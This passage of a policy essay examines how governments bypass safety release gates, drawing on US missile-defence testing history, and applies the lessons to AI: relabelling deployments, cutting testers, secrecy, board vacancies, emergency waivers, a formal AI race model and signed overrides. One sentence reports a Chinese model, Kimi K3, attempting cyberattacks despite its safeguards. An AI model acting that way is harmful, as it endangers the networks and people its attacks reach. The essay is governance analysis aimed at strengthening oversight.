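Preparing an alternative ceremony would help under all four designs. If the minister can celebrate an older, fully tested model, then by waiting they lose only the difference in value between the two ceremonies. If that difference is 0.5, even the minister with an unpublished advisory report would wait at 4.5%, almost as readily as an official who bore all the harm. But the organisers would need the alternative ready before day 15, since hardly anyone could plan a second ceremony in the remaining five days.

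## How a release gate is bypassed, and what delay costs

A government whose reviewers won't approve a system in time can often release it anyway without breaking any law. It can call the release something else, cut the reviewers' staff, keep their findings secret, replace the reviewers or declare an emergency. American missile defence has the longest record of such methods, starting with a decision by President George W. Bush in 2002.

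### Interceptors fielded as a test bed

American law bars a major weapons programme from going beyond limited early production until it has completed operational tests, in which service members use the weapon under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress set up the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

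On December 17, 2002, Bush announced that he had ordered a ground-based defence against long-range missiles, to begin operating in 2004, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004). Each interceptor rocket would carry a "kill vehicle", which would steer itself into the incoming warhead above the atmosphere. In a test less than a week before the announcement, the kill vehicle had failed to separate from its rocket and missed by hundreds of miles, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

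Bush was running for re-election in 2004, and that August he told workers at a Boeing plant in Pennsylvania that the United States would shoot down missiles fired by tyrants. Nobody has shown that the White House chose 2004 to deploy the missile defence system because of the election. When it made that choice, the United States had just left the treaty that banned such a system, and American officials had said that North Korea admitted to a secret uranium programme.

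The Pentagon deployed missile interceptors without triggering the legal requirement for operational testing. In 2002 the defence secretary let the Missile Defense Agency set its own procedures and milestones so that it could deploy new equipment as soon as possible, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. The agency put a few interceptors in silos, called the site a test bed, and never requested full production, which would have made the tests mandatory. Early in 2003 the administration asked Congress for an explicit exemption, but Congress did not grant it. When Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended realistic operational tests, the department replied that the law did not require them for equipment still in development.

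Meanwhile the agency was testing less than it had planned. It cancelled four of the six intercept tests due by October 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group that opposed the system. Across its whole programme it had dropped nine of 20, citing a shortage of missiles, among other reasons. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), published in February, found that the agency was acting on most of DOT&E's flight-test recommendations but would not finish many of them before September. A second GAO audit, also titled *Missile Defense* (2004) and published in April, reported that intercept tests had slipped by more than ten months and that half of the fiscal 2003 intercept attempts had succeeded.

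DOT&E's public assessment for that year, *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*, reported that ground tests had shown that the system's parts could connect and, to a limited extent, work together. The office put its fuller discussion in a classified report due in February 2005, three months after the election.

The agency put its first interceptors in the ground by the end of September 2004, as planned, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005). On December 15 it attempted its first intercept test in two years, which would also have been the first flight of the operational rocket with the kill vehicle. The interceptor never left its silo, according to *The Pathetic State of National Missile Defense* (Isaacs, 2005). Another launch failed in February 2005. The operational interceptor first hit a target in September 2006.

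Bush's order put missiles in silos by the chosen year, but without evidence that they worked. The Pentagon argued, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time, that an evolving system gives some protection sooner. GAO accepted that flexibility might help but found that it weakened accountability. North Korea did not attack, so the early system never had to intercept an attack. DOT&E now judges that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But the Missile Defense Agency kept fielding equipment before testing it. In 2008 it began installing an improved kill vehicle, which failed both its tests in 2010 and did not hit a target until 2014.

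A legislature can make relabelling harder by basing the gate on what a project does with a model instead of what it calls the event. An AI law could require approval whenever more than a set number of people can use a model, or when anyone connects it to an outside network or copies its weights to another organisation. Officials could still split one deployment into several small pilots, or stay just below the limit. Similarly, the Pentagon's testers fear that the military services could use a faster route for buying weapons to avoid testing. By February 2026, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

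### Cutting the testers' staff

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that he wrote that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cut could get weapons into use sooner but might remove an independent check.

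GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, after the Pentagon reversed part of the cut. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. The remaining staff took on more programmes each, some outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) noted that this is a risk, not a known case of harm.

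According to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, its staff observed three of the 14 missile defence test events held up to the end of May 2025 and two of the eight held afterwards. The staff cut therefore had no visible effect on attendance, though the numbers are small and attending tests is only part of the office's work. In December 2024, while still fully staffed, the office rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests.

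The reduction came shortly after the office disclosed that it would oversee testing of Golden Dome, the missile defence shield that Trump promised in May 2025 to finish in three years. *Pentagon schedules first major test for Golden Dome missile defense system* (Bertrand and Cohen, CNN, July 2025) reported this, and also that Hegseth had exempted the project from the usual oversight of the most expensive weapons and that the Pentagon had scheduled the first major test for the fourth quarter of 2028, just before the presidential election. A defence official told CNN the timing suggested that "they want a win to point to in November".

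The 2028 target is well supported, but the link to the election is less certain. The CNN report relied on two unnamed sources, and the official was inferring the motive from the date. Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* also attributed the date to unnamed defence officials. I found no published Pentagon schedule for the test. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, has publicly promised that the system will be operational by summer 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome will be operational by summer 2028*. If officials meant the fourth quarter of the federal fiscal year, the test would fall between July and September, which fits that promise. If they meant the calendar year, most of the quarter falls after the vote on November 7.

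Golden Dome's task has also become easier since it was promised. Trump's order of January 2025 sought a defence against every kind of missile attack by any adversary. The stage due by 2028 will mostly connect existing systems and concentrate on attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on national leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). More ambitious technology is due by 2035. Flight tests of space-based interceptors are due to begin in 2027. The first large-scale tests, in 2026, covered software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Testing in this order is sensible, but it also makes a success in 2028 more likely without showing that the full shield would work.

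Legislators can protect a testing office by fixing its budget as a share of the project's. Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026 has a weaker protection. It requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its duties, and the members who wrote to Hegseth believe he isn't complying. If nobody can release a system without the testers' approval, cutting their staff delays the project, which removes much of the motive for the cut. A minister could still keep the budget intact and fill the posts with people who know little about AI.

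### Keeping the results secret

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI, the government's civilian AI tester, to pause its public reports on AI models while Trump's June order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

The text of the instruction is not public, and there is little official confirmation of it. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), but he was reacting to press reports. In August, Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt. The White House later gave the Associated Press no specific answer about the centre,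 according to the AP story carried by ABC News. The halt was not total, because in July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The report is probably right about most of the centre's work, but no first-hand document confirms it.

The White House told companies in August that it would not publish the framework for testing their models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Despite an agreement in September, it later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

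Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But a gate that can only advise has little force unless ignoring it would be embarrassing. In the earlier anniversary example, publishing the report could lower the risk at which the minister would wait from 12% to 6%. If the risk is between those figures, the minister would wait if the report were published but go ahead if it were classified. A government that publishes critical tests of a rival's models but withholds tests of its own also makes its own models look safer than the evidence warrants.

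The law on DOT&E partly addresses this problem by requiring the office to send Congress an unclassified version of every classified report it submits. But according to the letter to Hegseth, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by July 31, 2026. A stronger law for AI would specify where and on what day to publish, and would require a short, fixed statement of which version was tested, which criteria it met, how many serious findings remain open and who approved the release. An attacker would learn little from this. Officials could still publish late or argue over what counts as serious, and a project whose existence is secret could not publish anything.

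### Emptying the board

A government can also change who decides, either by replacing board members or by leaving seats vacant. The effect of vacancies depends on how the law counts votes. If a release needs four votes from a five-member board, two vacancies make approval impossible. If it needs four-fifths of the members then serving, a president who leaves four seats empty needs only one loyal member. If the board can only veto releases, leaving every seat empty means that it can't block any.

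Vacancies can last a long time. The American board that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, leaving a backlog of about 3,800. For a release board, a law can require a fixed number of votes and let members stay until their successors arrive. But blocking a project gives the president a strong argument for abolishing the board, and a president and a friendly Senate can still fill it with enthusiasts for the project.

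Legal protection against dismissal is weaker in practice than on paper. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. A ruling eight months after a dismissal would come too late to protect a release gate tied to a date. A more practical protection is to block the release for a fixed period after any reviewer is dismissed, so that removing one the week before an anniversary guarantees missing it. The president could get around this by dismissing reviewers earlier, but that would give opponents more time to object.

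### Declaring an emergency

Most safety laws allow exceptions in a crisis, and an AI law probably should too. A government under cyberattack might need a defensive model that evaluators have not finished testing.

An emergency exception can become permanent. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did twice in 2019 over the border with Mexico. A waiver for AI should therefore expire after perhaps 30 days unless legislators vote to extend it, and it should cover only one named model and use.

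The claim that a rival is about to overtake the country would be the easiest emergency to declare and the hardest to check. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" before the 1960 election, but by late 1961 satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate division within a state project to track adversaries' progress. If a waiver had to be based on that division's written estimate, the people who wanted the release would not be the only ones describing the threat.

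### The case for speed

A strong release gate can harm the public through delay, and the people who run it may not bear that harm. Suppose 20 more days of testing would cut the chance of a serious flaw from 2% to 1.9%. If the flaw would cause 100 units of harm, waiting prevents an expected 0.1 units. If the delay causes the public 1 unit of harm, through untreated illnesses or undefended networks, the project should release. But a reviewer who bears a fifth of the harm from a flaw and none of the harm from delay gains 0.02 units by waiting, and will wait. Officials saw both kinds of harm raised in the argument over the COVID-19 vaccines, when people died during the wait.

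Each time the board refuses a release, legislators could require it to publish its estimate of the harm from delay alongside its estimate of the risk. The risk would still be more vivid, because the people harmed by a faulty system are usually easier to identify than those an earlier release would have helped. That favors refusal, but in a state project the reviewers may answer to the leader who wants the release by a certain date, so the bias may well be toward approval.

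Deadlines also get work done. Without one, the reactor companies would probably still have been designing in July 2026, like many government projects that have no date. A leader can keep that benefit by attaching the date to an earlier step, such as handing a frozen model to evaluators by the anniversary. That gives the engineers a deadline without imposing one on the evaluators.

Elected leaders have a claim to the release decision that experts lack, because how much risk a country should accept, and for what benefit, is a question of values, and voters can remove a president but not a board. A leader may also know things about a rival that reviewers don't. But legislators are elected too, so a gate they wrote into law also has democratic authority. The argument supports letting the leader overrule the board openly, but not hiding the evaluators' findings, since voters can't judge a decision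 they don't know about.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a well-known formal model of the worry about rivals. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which slows it by that amount. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

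A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up is content to lose as long as

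s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a smaller lead, it would like to be safer, but the runner-up would then skimp on safety and overtake it.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 94% |

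The pattern in these percentages explains why close rivals take more risk, but the units are arbitrary, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can raise the danger, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is has less reason to cut safety to exactly the level that wins.

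Merging a country's companies into a single state project removes part of this race. Suppose two American companies are 0.05 apart, with enmity of 0.5 between them, and a foreign rival is 0.3 behind the leader. In the model, the chance of disaster is 90%. If the government merges the companies, the nearest rival is the foreign one. Enmity between states is probably higher, say 0.9, but the chance of disaster still falls to about 67%. The merger could cancel this reduction if it provoked the rival into a larger programme, or helped the rival's spies by putting everything in one place. Even a project with no rival could hurry to meet an anniversary, which the model leaves out.

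If the model is extended to include a binding gate, the gate can leave the leader better off even though it loses the race. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. Without a gate, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose the leader's law requires a safety level of 0.9, and the rival knows this. The rival can win with a level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. The leader values a safe win by the rival half as much as its own victory, so its expected payoff rises from 0.2 (a 20% chance of victory) to about 0.4 (an 80% chance of an outcome worth half as much). With the same lead and required safety level, the leader does better with the gate at any enmity between about 0.15 and 0.85.

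A government that regards a rival's victory as nearly as bad as catastrophe would still prefer to race. The result also assumes that the rival understands the danger and uses the extra time to be safer. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary would choose low safety anyway, so a gate would only give it the lead. The case for a strong national gate therefore depends partly on whether rivals can learn the test results, which is a reason to share evidence of danger even with an adversary. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a project should keep the option of giving up the race, because a powerful uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone wherever it was built.

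### An override that someone must sign

A law can also let the leader release a system that has not passed the gate, but only if the leader signs the decision. American law already has similar rules. The defence secretary can waive certain live-fire tests of a weapon, but must certify to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. A president who orders a covert operation abroad must sign a written "finding" and report it to the congressional intelligence committees.

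For an AI system, the document could name the exact version and use, the criteria it failed, the evaluators' estimate of the risk, the benefit the leader expects from not waiting, and an expiry date. It should reach legislators some days before the release so they have time to act on it, with the board's dissent attached and any secret evidence in an annex.

Requiring the leader to sign an override makes the leader easier to blame, which raises the share of the harm that the leader expects to bear. A signed override also gives a government in a real emergency an honest alternative to calling a deployment a pilot or dismissing the board. But if the conditions for using it are too burdensome, officials will go back to those quieter methods, so an override probably needs to be quick to use and impossible to hide.

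A leader can evade even this, as the history of covert operations shows. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved a shipment of missiles to Iran, and the national security adviser later destroyed the finding. In another, signed in January 1986, Reagan instructed officials not to tell Congress. Congress responded in 1991 by banning retroactive findings and requiring written ones. In extraordinary circumstances, however, a president may still inform only eight senior members, who can't discuss what they hear.

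The same could happen with a secret AI project, where the few legislators who received the document might be unable to warn anyone. A law could require the government to publish a version of the document after a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that the leader would know when the signature would become public. A signature is too weak a condition for publishing a model's weights, because later scrutiny could not undo the release. The law could require the legislature to vote before any such release.
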